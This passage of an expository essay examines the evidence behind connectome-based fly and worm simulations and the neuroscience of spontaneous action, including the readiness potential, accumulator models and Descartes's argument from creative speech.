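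The simulation uses the connectome when the brain model runs. A signal from the antenna has to travel through the wiring to the grooming neurons, and a signal from the taste neurons has to reach the motor neuron MN9. That the signals get there is a real result, but Shiu and colleagues had already obtained it without a simulated body.

The Eon fly's wiring contributes nothing to how its legs move. In a living fly, the nerve cord uses about 20,000 neurons to turn descending signals into steps. The Eon fly has no nerve cord, so controllers trained to imitate flies supply its gait and grooming movements. Staff at Eon Systems also chose by hand how strongly a descending neuron affects, for example, the speed of a turn. The simulated fly's visual activity comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' model, and the company calls it "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

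The program reads only a handful of descending neurons, while *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* puts the total at about 1,300. Eon's staff picked that handful because experiments had already linked each neuron to a behaviour. People who knew what each neuron does wrote g in the general equation, so the model assumes this part of the behaviour. The 91% matches the share of the bodiless model's testable predictions that came true, so it doesn't describe the embodied fly. The company's technical account reports no comparable test of the fly in the video.

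Reports differ on whether Eon used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that the company used it to connect the pieces. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon with earlier projects that had relied on it. Eon says its staff set the link between brain and body by hand and slightly modified existing walking controllers, which had been trained by imitation. It mentions reinforcement learning only as another way to set the link, and as the method behind a different body model that it did not use. Imitation can itself be trained by reinforcement learning, which may explain the confusion. Outsiders can't check which account is right because Eon has not published the details, but in either case the simulated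 fly's walk came from training rather than from the connectome.

### Uploading, emulation and simulation

Eon's defence is partly that it admitted most of this. Andregg acknowledged in his announcement that the company couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model can't form long-term memories. The technical account adds that hunger, hormones and arousal are largely missing, and it warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough. It compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let one predict a good deal about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but being able to steer a car doesn't show that one understands its engine.

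Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The company's chief executive has argued that uploading comes in levels. On that view, the bodiless model of 2024 was already a partial upload, and so was any other model with some real wiring, which makes the term too broad to be of much use.

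Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines an emulation as a system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. A program that emulates the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, can run the old software unmodified because it recreates the machine's instructions and timing. A simulation, by contrast, can produce the right behaviour by any method. A model fly would count as an emulation only if its neurons fired in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly had no task to perform.

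Carboncopies Foundation argues that a simulated body with built-in walking controllers can hide a brain model's faults, because the controllers turn even a badly timed signal into a proper step. The virtual world hides faults too, since there may be only one sensible action at each moment. A short script with rules for dust and food might produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who worked on the motion-vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

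### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington began a demonstration of this problem in December 2025 and hurried to finish it when Eon's video appeared. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. They built the brain from the *C. elegans* connectome, much as the earlier models were built, and trained none of it. The fly had 42 actuators to move its legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. The researchers connected the sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, ignoring what those neurons detect in a worm.

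An artificial network, called a decoder, connected the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. It was trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a many-layered network) until the legs moved like those of real flies in recordings.

A simulated fly, controlled through a decoder by a model of a worm's nervous system, walked very realistically, with a fly's joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms move by wiggling, and they have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Brunton and colleagues concluded that nothing can be learned about either animal from the model. The worm's neurons became active in regular cycles only because feedback from the stepping legs drove them, and the decoder could turn that activity into leg movements regardless of what the neurons do in a worm.

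The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 as a preprint with reviews, before any revision. Its editors rated the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods. According to the reviews, the largest gap is a missing control, because Brunton and colleagues claimed that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's but didn't test one. Two reviewers noted that worms move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might supply a rhythm that suits walking, and using them might fail for a behaviour such as navigating by sight. One of them also asked how anyone would have recognised the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

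That is a hard question, because a model with the right animal's brain gives nobody a reason to be suspicious. The tempting inference is that if a model behaves like the animal, it must produce the behaviour in the way the animal does. Probability theory makes clear when this fails:

odds that the model is right, given the behaviour = odds beforehand × P(behaviour if right) / P(behaviour if wrong)

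Lifelike walking supports a model only if a wrong model would be unlikely to walk. The sphinx is certainly wrong and it walks, so with a trained decoder the last fraction is close to 1 and walking hardly changes the odds. Walking doesn't require a connectome either. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to mimic real flies.

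Eon's fly differs from the sphinx because, by the company's account, it has a hand-made link instead of a trained decoder. But Eon's controllers make the fly walk whenever they receive a forward command, so the same fraction is close to 1 for a different reason.

### Controls that make behaviour count as evidence

Researchers need tests that a wrong model would fail. The obvious one is to shuffle the wiring and run the model again. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They used the fly connectome as the architecture of a controller and trained its other parts. In slow, straight walking, the controller's heading was off by 4.96 degrees. A rewired version, in which each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, was off by 7.84 degrees after the same training, and an ordinary artificial network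 by 6.76.

The simulated fly with the real wiring scored better and learned faster, but the one with shuffled wiring could also walk. The real wiring kept its advantage even when Jin and colleagues removed the synapse counts and the distinction between excitation and inhibition. Without that distinction, the connections can't carry activity the way a fly's do, so the better score is weak evidence that the model works like a fly inside.

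The result also depends on what the shuffle preserves. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foragers, some with compressed fly wiring and others with randomised wiring. Two standard ways of shuffling created a shortcut from smell to movement by sending more than 10% of the smell neurons' output straight to the descending motor groups, compared with 0.012% in the connectome. Park found no difference in fitness averaged over the whole run, and the connectome was behind at the last test. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), another study of such comparisons, concludes that an advantage over rewired networks is not enough evidence on its own, and that the model must also keep performing the task when constrained by independent measurements.

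A second control removes the trained interface. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two nerve-cord maps with no trained parts and no body. They stimulated only a pair of descending neurons that trigger walking, and read the output directly from the motor neurons. They also built 30 rewired networks for each map, and wrote down their criteria before seeing the results.

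Rhythm was easy to produce. For one map, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and for the other, 14 were. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles alternate. On a scale where 1 means every opposing pair alternates perfectly, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. The real wiring did better because it has the inhibitory cross-connections already seen in the knee jerk. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the alternation disappeared, though the second map missed some of their criteria in the strictest version of this test. The sphinx's reviewers were therefore right to worry about rhythmic behaviour, since many wrong networks produce it.

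The other two controls compare the model with living animals. Researchers can use the model to predict what removing or silencing particular neurons will do, then do the same to the animal. They can also compare activity inside the model with recordings from real neurons, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for motion vision, though their model has no body.

### The closest attempt so far

No published model appears to have passed all four controls. The closest is probably the one in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which is built from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. It has 172,433 neurons and keeps every parameter of Shiu and colleagues' model unchanged. Two fixed rules connect it to the NeuroMechFly body. One sets the firing of sensory neurons from smells and approaching objects, and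 the other sets the gait from the firing of leg motor neurons.

Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with rewired connections. When the researchers switched off the flies' senses and replayed their leg commands, the flies reached 2%, so they had not been finding the odours by following a fixed route that happened to work.

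This is much better evidence than a video of a walking fly, but the interface still produces some of the behaviour. The gait rule turns the firing of motor neurons into forward stepping, so the wiring doesn't have to produce the steps. Removing the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells, cut the average to 3.45 sources out of 32. This lesion result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interface takes part of its steering signal from the mushroom body's output neurons, so damage there would impair steering almost by design. *The cyborg fly*, a later study, rebuilds a published odour-navigation loop to find out where its dependence on wiring comes from.

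Outside the simulated body, Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles. Seven met their criteria and stopped working when the wiring was shuffled. The pathway from LC10a, one of the visual channels in the toggle switch described earlier, failed because it also carried a signal in the shuffled network. Another pathway, from the giant fibre (the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump) to a motor neuron for the jump, worked only after the researchers manually added the gap junctions missing from the map. In the simulated body, stronger drive to the legs on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

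The model did worst when compared with recorded activity. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, but in the model it activated 68%. The researchers could bring the figure into the fly's range by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength, but they needed measurements from flies to know that range. Without that change, the Kenyon cells stayed silent until input arrived, and then about two thirds of them kept firing after it stopped.

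## What causes an action that nothing prompted?

The fly models described so far do nothing until something excites them, and the simulated worm stayed inactive until Randi and colleagues drove some of its neurons. But a living fly in an empty box keeps turning, and a person at a bus stop shifts from one leg to the other. These actions are spontaneous, meaning they have no identifiable external trigger at the time, though they may still have causes inside the animal.

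Different aspects of the same action can have different causes. Tired muscles may explain why a person standing at a bus stop shifts their weight, but not why they do it at that second or why they shift onto the left leg. Most experiments on spontaneous action explain only one of these aspects, usually the timing.

### Flies in a featureless arena

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and hung each one inside a white, evenly lit cylinder. The fly beat its wings in place while a meter measured how hard it was turning left or right. The cylinder had no landmarks and did not react to the fly's movements, so the fly saw the same thing for the whole 30 minutes.

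The 13 flies in this group received constant input, yet each made hundreds of sudden turns, which in free flight can rotate a fly 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. If a fly's behaviour were a fixed response to its input, constant input should have produced constant behaviour. The fly could still be a fixed-response machine with some noise in it, which Maye and colleagues called the robot hypothesis. To test it, they worked out what pattern different kinds of noise would leave in the gaps between turns.

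In the simplest random process, a Poisson process, the fly is equally likely to turn at every instant. Long gaps between turns are then rare, and the flies had more of them than such a process would produce. In a more complicated one, a Cox process, the chance of turning itself drifts up and down at random. This produced enough long gaps, but it did not match the order of the flies' gaps. Shuffling the flies' gaps changed a standard measure of structure in the sequence, so the length of a gap depended partly on the gaps before it. Shuffling the gaps from a simulated Cox process did not reliably change that measure. The researchers also tried a chain of random processes in which each one sets the rate of the next. In such a chain, earlier gaps have some influence on later ones, but even the most elaborate version had weaker long-range correlations than the flies did.

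Finally, they used part of each record to forecast the rest. The forecasts improved when the method allowed nonlinear rules, in which an effect need not be proportional to its cause. The improvement was slight for the gaps between turns and clearer for the raw record of turning force. Nonlinear rules would not have improved forecasts of pure noise, so some of the variation must come from a process that follows rules.

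A rule with no randomness in it can still produce results that look random and are impossible to forecast for long. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with 4x(1 − x). If the starting number is 0.300, the eighth result is about 0.45. If it is 0.301, the first result differs by less than 0.002, but the eighth is about 0.72. Someone who knew the rule, but knew the starting number only to two decimal places, could not predict the eighth result. Maye and colleagues think that a small number of circuits in the fly's brain work in this unstable way, with some ordinary noise added. They suggest that evolution favoured such circuits because an animal that turns predictably is easy to catch.

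This means that knowing f, W and θ in the general equation exactly would not be enough to predict when a fly will turn. One would also need to know the state x more precisely than anyone could measure it, and the prediction would still fail after a while.

The evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers recorded no neurons and inferred the instability from the statistics of turning. They also simulated an agent made of three linked nonlinear units, but couldn't get it to turn like a fly and show the nonlinear signature at the same time. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, from 2023, re-analysed the recordings with other measures and also found little randomness, but it included no new flies.

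A fly on a hook in a blank cylinder is also in an unusual situation. Censi, Straw and colleagues (2013) studied freely flying flies in *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila*, and found that a single feature of what the fly saw was enough to explain 93% of its decisions to turn. The two results are compatible, since a fly can have an internal source of turns that mostly shows when there is nothing to see. But the second result suggests that this source accounts for much less of a fly's ordinary flight than one might conclude from the hook experiment. Neither experiment identifies the neurons that start a turn.

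### One smell and two responses

Biologists have found neurons that link smell to movement in the worm. The sensory neuron AWC detects attractive smells and connects to two interneurons, AIB and AVA, which both connect to a third, RIM. All three interneurons are active when the worm reverses, so quieting them keeps it moving forward, towards the smell.

*NMDAR-mediated modulation of gap junction circuit regulates olfactory learning in C. elegans* summarises how the worm's neurons respond when the smell arrives. The sensory neuron AWC goes quiet every time, but the three interneurons sometimes fall silent and sometimes stay active, and they tend to do so together. The worm therefore detects the smell reliably, and the variation begins one synapse later.

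In 2015, Andrew Gordus and colleagues found that the response depended on which of the three interneurons were already active when the smell arrived. The smell nearly always quieted the group during some patterns of activity but often failed to during others. When the researchers artificially put the neurons into a favourable pattern, both the neurons and the worm responded more reliably. Because the researchers changed the pattern themselves, this is good evidence that it is a cause of the worm's behaviour.

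The result explains which action a worm takes after a given smell, but not how the three neurons came to be in one state or the other. Part of the answer is that they switch by themselves. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) reports recordings from worms held still in a small chamber. AVA, AIB, RIM and several neurons that work with them switched spontaneously between high and low activity, typically three or four times in 12 minutes. Each time, the neurons that drive forward movement switched the opposite way. The connections among AIB, RIM and AVA run in both directions and include gap junctions. *Decoding the intensity of sensory input by two glutamate receptors in one* describes this arrangement as a built-in generator of variability that triggers random reversals. The wiring diagram therefore shows a loop that could switch,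 but not which state the loop is in when the smell arrives.

### The readiness potential

Nobody can record every neuron in a person's head, so research on spontaneous action in humans began with the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the combined voltage of very many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked people to move a finger repeatedly, whenever they liked, and found that the voltage over the middle of the head slowly became more negative before each movement. This change, which they called the readiness potential, can start as much as two seconds before the movement.

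The readiness potential is too small to see clearly in a single recording because other brain activity swamps it. Researchers find it by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it.

Benjamin Libet used the readiness potential in 1983 to time a decision. His participants watched a spot move quickly round a clock face and flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning ahead. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average they placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential had begun about 550 milliseconds before it, which left a gap of about a third of a second in which the brain seemed to be preparing a movement that the person had not yet decided to make. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously. (What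 this would mean for free will is the subject of the next section.)

Libet's conclusion is about when people move. Before the trial began, his participants had agreed to move, and he had told them which movement to make. *The performance of mind* (2026) emphasizes that the conscious intention to move existed before the readiness potential started, and that only the awareness of the exact moment came late. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the readiness potential begins when the brain decides, which few people questioned for decades.

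A later experiment, by Soon and colleagues in 2008, addressed which action people choose. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes how they used brain scans to predict a choice up to a few seconds before the person felt they had made it. The predictions were only about 60% accurate, when guessing would have given 50%. A weak early bias towards one option would be enough to produce that accuracy.

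### Single neurons before the urge

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, recorded directly from single neurons in 12 patients whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs. Doctors had placed electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where the seizures began. The patients performed Libet's task, pressing a key when they felt the urge.

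The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small group that the recording could not separate. Of these, 760 were in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, which includes the supplementary motor area. In 128 of the 760, or 17%, firing in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge differed from firing a second or two earlier, compared with 8% in the temporal lobe. Fried and colleagues found that 55 of the 128 sped up and 73 slowed down. A scalp electrode could not have separated the two groups because it measures summed activity.

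They then trained a program to distinguish activity just before the urge from activity well before it. Guessing would have been right half the time. Using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, pooled across patients and sessions, the program was right 70% of the time about a second before the urge and more than 80% of the time half a second before it. With 37 units recorded together in one patient, it was right 73% of the time half a second before the urge. The program could also estimate when the patient would report the urge. Its estimates were early by 152 milliseconds on average, with a typical spread of 370 milliseconds.

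Three patients could also choose which hand to use, and the activity predicted their choice well above chance. This is some evidence about which action people choose, though it comes from only 83 units.

The program sorted activity only from trials that ended in a movement. It learned to distinguish activity near an urge from activity slightly earlier in the same trial. Nobody checked how often the same pattern appears when no urge follows. If it appears often, the pattern isn't a decision, because it usually leads to nothing. Fried and colleagues said that the changes might not cause the urge, and that a gradual rise in the average can come from sudden jumps at different times in different trials.

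Separate evidence suggests that activity in this region can cause urges. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes earlier work in which electrical stimulation of the medial frontal cortex gave patients an urge to move a specific body part. Stronger stimulation at the same place made that part move. But an electric current is a strong, sudden input, and the slow change before a spontaneous movement might not have the same effect.

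### A model made of noise and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential isn't preparation at all. Their model has a single quantity, x, which stands for how close the motor system is to producing a movement. In each small step of time it changes by

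δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step and δx is the change in x. I is the urgency, a constant push towards movement that comes from having agreed to move before too long. The leak, k, pulls x back more strongly the larger x is. ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at every step from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and c sets how much effect it has. When x reaches a threshold, β, the person moves.

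The values that best matched how long people waited were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and β = 0.298, with c set at 0.1. Without the noise, x would rise until the push and the pull were equal, at I/k = 0.22, and stay there. It would never reach the threshold of 0.298, so the person would never move. The noise makes x wander around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which puts the threshold well within its range, so x will eventually cross it.

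Suppose that x is 0.25. The researchers used steps of a thousandth of a second, but steps of a tenth of a second are easier to follow:

| Step | x before | Push minus leak | ξ | Effect of noise | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | −0.0015 | 1.2 | +0.0379 | 0.2864 |
| 2 | 0.2864 | −0.0033 | −0.5 | −0.0158 | 0.2673 |
| 3 | 0.2673 | −0.0024 | 1.1 | +0.0348 | 0.2997 |

At the third step, x passes 0.298 and the person moves. If the last random number had been 1.0 instead of 1.1, x would have ended at 0.2966 and the person would have kept waiting. Nothing before the third step determined that the person would move then.

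The average of many such runs nevertheless shows a slow rise that starts long before the movement. A coin-tossing game shows why. A player adds 1 to a total for heads, subtracts 1 for tails, and stops when the total first reaches 5. If the player lines up many games at their final toss and averages the totals at each step before it, the average climbs steadily towards 5, although each toss is random. This happens because the average includes only stretches that ended at 5, and a total that has just reached 5 must have been close to it shortly before.

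The same happens with x, because it changes slowly. A fluctuation in x fades at the rate k, so after s seconds a fraction e^(−0.5s) of it remains on average. In this type of process, which *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies as a biased Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, that holds looking backwards in time as well as forwards. If x is at the threshold now, its average value s seconds ago was roughly

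0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s)

where 0.078 is the distance from the resting level to the threshold. This gives 0.231 four seconds before the movement, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the crossing. The curve is only approximate, because each run has to stop at its first crossing, which makes the real average a little lower beforehand. But it has the shape of the readiness potential, turned upside down because the potential is negative.

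Schurger and colleagues chose the model's three adjustable values, I, k and β, to match people's waiting times. Without changing these values, they found that the model's average closely matched the measured readiness potential from three seconds to 150 milliseconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). The model does not cover the last 150 milliseconds because, they think, x has crossed the threshold by then and the brain is carrying out the movement.

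This would remove Libet's gap. If the decision is the crossing of the threshold, it comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the participants in this experiment placed their urge at 152 milliseconds. On this account, they did not notice their decision late, because they had not made one earlier. If x often comes close to the threshold and falls back, the model would also explain why engineers get too many false alarms when they try to use the readiness potential to let people operate machines by intending to move.

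In the model, the agreement to move explains why x gets near the threshold, and the fluctuations explain when it crosses. The model doesn't cover which movement the person makes. The researchers suggest that when someone is equally inclined to reach for a coffee or a muffin, fluctuations might also determine which one they reach for, but they didn't test this.

### Interrupting people at random

A second experiment tested whether the motor system is always drifting towards and away from the threshold by interrupting it at random moments. Participants did Libet's task as before, but sometimes heard a click and had to press the button at once. The computer chose the time of the click, so nobody could have been preparing for it. If the model was right, people would respond fastest when x happened to be high already, so their fast responses would follow a small readiness potential that began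 before the click.

In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative in trials with the fastest third of responses than in those with the slowest third. People might simply have been about to move anyway, but the researchers had told participants to report such coincidences, which happened in about 4% of trials, and left those trials out. Fast responses also didn't come later in the trial, when people might have become generally more ready.

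The result comes from only 13 people. It shows that a slow negative change can occur without a decision to move, which the traditional account did not predict, but it doesn't establish that fluctuations start unprompted movements. Changes in a person's alertness, for example, might affect both the voltage and the speed of their response. Schurger and colleagues wrote that their study shows what the readiness potential could be, without proving that it is so.

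### Objections to the model

The model's good fit is weaker evidence for it if other models fit as well. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argued that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect, since a model with no randomness during the build-up can explain the data in a similar way. In one such model, activity climbs in a straight line to the threshold and only the steepness of the climb varies between trials, so the time of each movement is fixed once the climb begins. If the threshold is 0.3, a climb of 0.05 per second leads to movement after six seconds, and a climb of 0.03 per second leads to movement after ten.

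They also objected that the noise gets too much credit. With the published values, the constant push alone raises x from zero to 0.22, nearly three quarters of the way to the threshold, so noise accounts only for the last part of the rise.

Another difficulty is that EEG recordings become more alike from trial to trial before an action. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a target and could skip the wait whenever they liked. In other trials, they skipped when instructed. The recordings became more alike before both kinds of skip, but more so before the self-initiated ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise also decreased as the action approached. A systematic decrease in noise looks like a kind of preparation, even if noise still determines the exact moment of the action.

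*Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (2026) provides more direct support for preparation. Twenty-eight people bent an elbow at times of their own choosing, against different loads and at different speeds. The readiness potential grew with the load. It isn't obvious why fluctuations in a general readiness to move would depend on the weight. A defender of the accumulator could answer that moving a heavier load requires reaching a higher threshold, which would also make the average larger, but the 2012 model doesn't include this.

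Other recent results favour the accumulator. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) reports that the voltage before a decision to press the button shifts in the negative direction in only about two thirds of single trials, and in the positive direction in the rest. If every voluntary movement required a readiness potential, the negative shift should appear in every trial, although background activity could hide a small one.

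In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) examined whether people are aware of the build-up. In earlier studies, researchers had interrupted people with a tone and asked whether they were already preparing to move. They found a readiness potential before the tone when people said yes but not when they said no, which suggested that the potential and the conscious intention go together. Gavenas and colleagues also told people to stop moving when they heard the tone. In some trials people couldn't stop and pressed the button within a fifth of a second. With these trials excluded, the voltage before the tone no longer depended on whether people said they had been preparing, but the difference reappeared when the trials were added back to the "yes" answers. The earlier result may therefore have come from trials in which it was already too late to stop.

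This counts against the view that the early readiness potential is a conscious intention. It counts less against Libet, who thought the early part was unconscious, because unconscious preparation would be there whether or not people reported it. The researchers' simulations supported an accumulator whose level people can partly sense when asked, but they concede that the competing models are hard to tell apart.

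Given the accumulator model, it is unsafe to treat the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision. It is still unclear whether the build-up is mostly fluctuation, mostly preparation, or some of each.

### Where the fluctuations come from

The fluctuations in the accumulator model are an assumption, added through the term cξ√Δt using a random-number generator. Deriving spontaneous action from the parts of a brain would require showing that networks of neurons produce slow fluctuations by themselves.

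The two-unit example from earlier shows one possible cause. When the connection strength s is 0.5, a disturbance fades quickly. When s is 0.99, it fades fifty times more slowly, because each unit restores almost all of what the other loses. Brief random inputs then add up to long, slow swings. *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall* (2025) found the same principle in simulated networks of many units, where the size of the slow fluctuations depended mainly on how close the network was to the point at which activity would sustain itself.

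In 2024 Gavenas, Rutishauser and colleagues built a network of simulated spiking neurons. The neurons form clusters, with stronger connections within clusters than between them. The clusters compete, so one occasionally becomes more active and suppresses the others. Some of the synapses act slowly, which keeps a cluster active for longer once it has started. Activity in the network sometimes drifted upwards over about two seconds until it crossed a threshold, although nothing had prompted it. The model also led to a prediction that the simple accumulator can't provide, because the accumulator has no neurons. Neurons that ramp up together should already show correlated firing before the ramp begins, since they belong to the same cluster. The researchers found this correlation in recordings from the human medial frontal cortex.

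A build-up like the one before a spontaneous movement can come from wiring and parameters, without a separate part of the brain that decides to start it. But the prediction concerns how neurons are related to each other, and a network preparing a movement might also have such clusters. Uri Maoz, one of the researchers, told Technology Networks (*How the brain initiates spontaneous actions*) that scientists are too ready to see a cause in what may be only a correlation. *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states* (Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani, 2025) also reports untriggered slow ramps in a brain-constrained model of frontal and temporal areas.

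Some of the variation in a real brain probably comes from chance molecular events, such as the opening of channels in a cell's membrane, and some from unstable activity of the kind that Maye and colleagues inferred in flies. An outside observer can't easily tell the two apart. In either case, the wiring and parameters would give the spread of waiting times before movements, but not when any one movement will happen.

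### Removing the neurons

Recordings alone may never settle whether a build-up causes an action, because something else could cause both. The direct test is to interfere with the neurons, as Gordus and colleagues did in the worm. *Ramp-to-threshold dynamics in a hindbrain population controls the timing of spontaneous saccades* (2021) describes such an experiment in young zebrafish, which flick their eyes from side to side even when there is nothing to look at. A group of neurons in the hindbrain becomes more active over several seconds before a flick. When the researchers killed neurons of this type, the flicks came later.

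The group's activity reached about the same level each time before the eyes moved, and the faster it climbed, the sooner they moved. A few seconds into a climb, the researchers could predict reasonably well when the eyes would move by extending the line to the threshold. This resembles the straight-line model more than the one in which noise determines the timing at the last moment, so fish eye movements and human finger movements may not start in the same way. It remains to be explained why one climb is steeper than the next. The researchers' model assumes that the group adds up a signal from neurons outside it, so the explanation would have to come from that signal.

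## Could a complete mechanism leave free action unexplained?

Finding the neurons that time an eye movement in the zebrafish raised the further question of what drives those neurons. According to an argument that goes back to the seventeenth century, even if biologists answered every such question about a person and knew the whole mechanism, they still could not explain why that person freely says one thing and not another.

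### The argument from ordinary speech

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), treated most of what bodies do as mechanical. He noted that severed heads keep moving for a while and bite the earth, and he thought nobody could tell a well-made mechanical ape from a real one. But he thought people could tell a mechanical human from a real one. It might cry out when touched in one place and ask what they wanted when touched in another, but it could not arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. It would also fail at some ordinary tasks, however well it did others. He argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on any occasion. He called it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to have enough arrangements for the whole of life.

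Descartes thought that animals lack reason, not the organs of speech, because parrots can pronounce words, and people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs. He concluded that the human soul could not have come from matter.

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived the observation about speech without the conclusion about the soul. Chomsky, in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, calls it the creative aspect of language use, and describes it as unboundedness together with freedom from control by stimuli. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours*, adds that speech must also be appropriate, and that only the combination counts as creative. In steps, the argument is:

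1. There is no limit to the number of different things a person can say.
2. Nothing in a person's surroundings controls which of them the person says, so speech is not determined.
3. What the person says usually suits the situation, so speech is not random.
4. Science can explain events only as determined, as random, or as some mixture of the two.
5. Science therefore cannot explain what people say, even with a complete account of the mechanism that lets them speak.

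Descartes thought that no machine could speak as people do, mainly because human speech is unbounded, but mathematicians have since shown that a finite mechanism can have unbounded output. *The Galilean Challenge* (Chomsky, 2017) credits Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others with showing how a finite object such as a brain could generate infinitely many expressions. Two rules are enough to do this: "Anna" is a name for a person, and any name for a person followed by "'s sister" is also a name for a person. These rules produce "Anna's sister", "Anna's sister's sister" and so on for ever, without a separate arrangement for each phrase.

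Rules of this kind specify what someone could say, but not what they will say. Chomsky compares this with arithmetic, where multiplying two numbers in one's head takes memory as well as knowledge of how to multiply. He thinks linguists have learned a good deal about the system of rules, but that its free creative use "remains a mystery".

The claim about stimuli comes from Chomsky's 1959 critique of Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as a learned response to stimuli. Someone who sees a red chair may say "red", or "chair", or ask who left the door open. Skinner could attribute the first response to the colour and the second to the object, but he could identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. Chomsky objected that a stimulus identified in this way is no longer part of the outside world.

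This is a good objection to Skinner, because it shows that the input u in the general equation does not fix the behaviour y by itself. But the same is true of the worm, whose response to a smell depended on which of three neurons were already active, and nobody concludes that science cannot explain the worm's movements. According to Carchidi, no list of bodily states corresponds to what people say either. That is probably right, but a human brain has so many possible states that it may never be in the same one twice, so nobody could write the list even if each state completely determined the next word.

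The argument therefore uses "determined" in two senses. In step 2 it means determined by the surroundings, which makes the claim plausible. In step 4 it has to mean determined by everything that came before, including the state of the brain, and nobody has shown that speech isn't determined in that sense. A chess program might rate every legal move and pick at random among the best three. The position on the board wouldn't determine its move, it could play more different games than anyone could list, and its moves would suit the position, but anyone with the code could explain all of this.

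A defender of the argument can reply that the programmer gave the program its goal. Carchidi stresses that appropriate speech has no such fixed goal, since people change the subject, make jokes or say something only because it occurred to them. An account of speech would have to explain how purposes like these arise and change, and the chess program is no help with that. So there is a real gap in what anyone can explain. But the argument needs a reason why no mechanism could fill it, and Descartes's own reason has become weaker now that language models reply sensibly to sentences nobody has written before. (Carchidi denies that this amounts to creative use.)

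### Is there a puppeteer?

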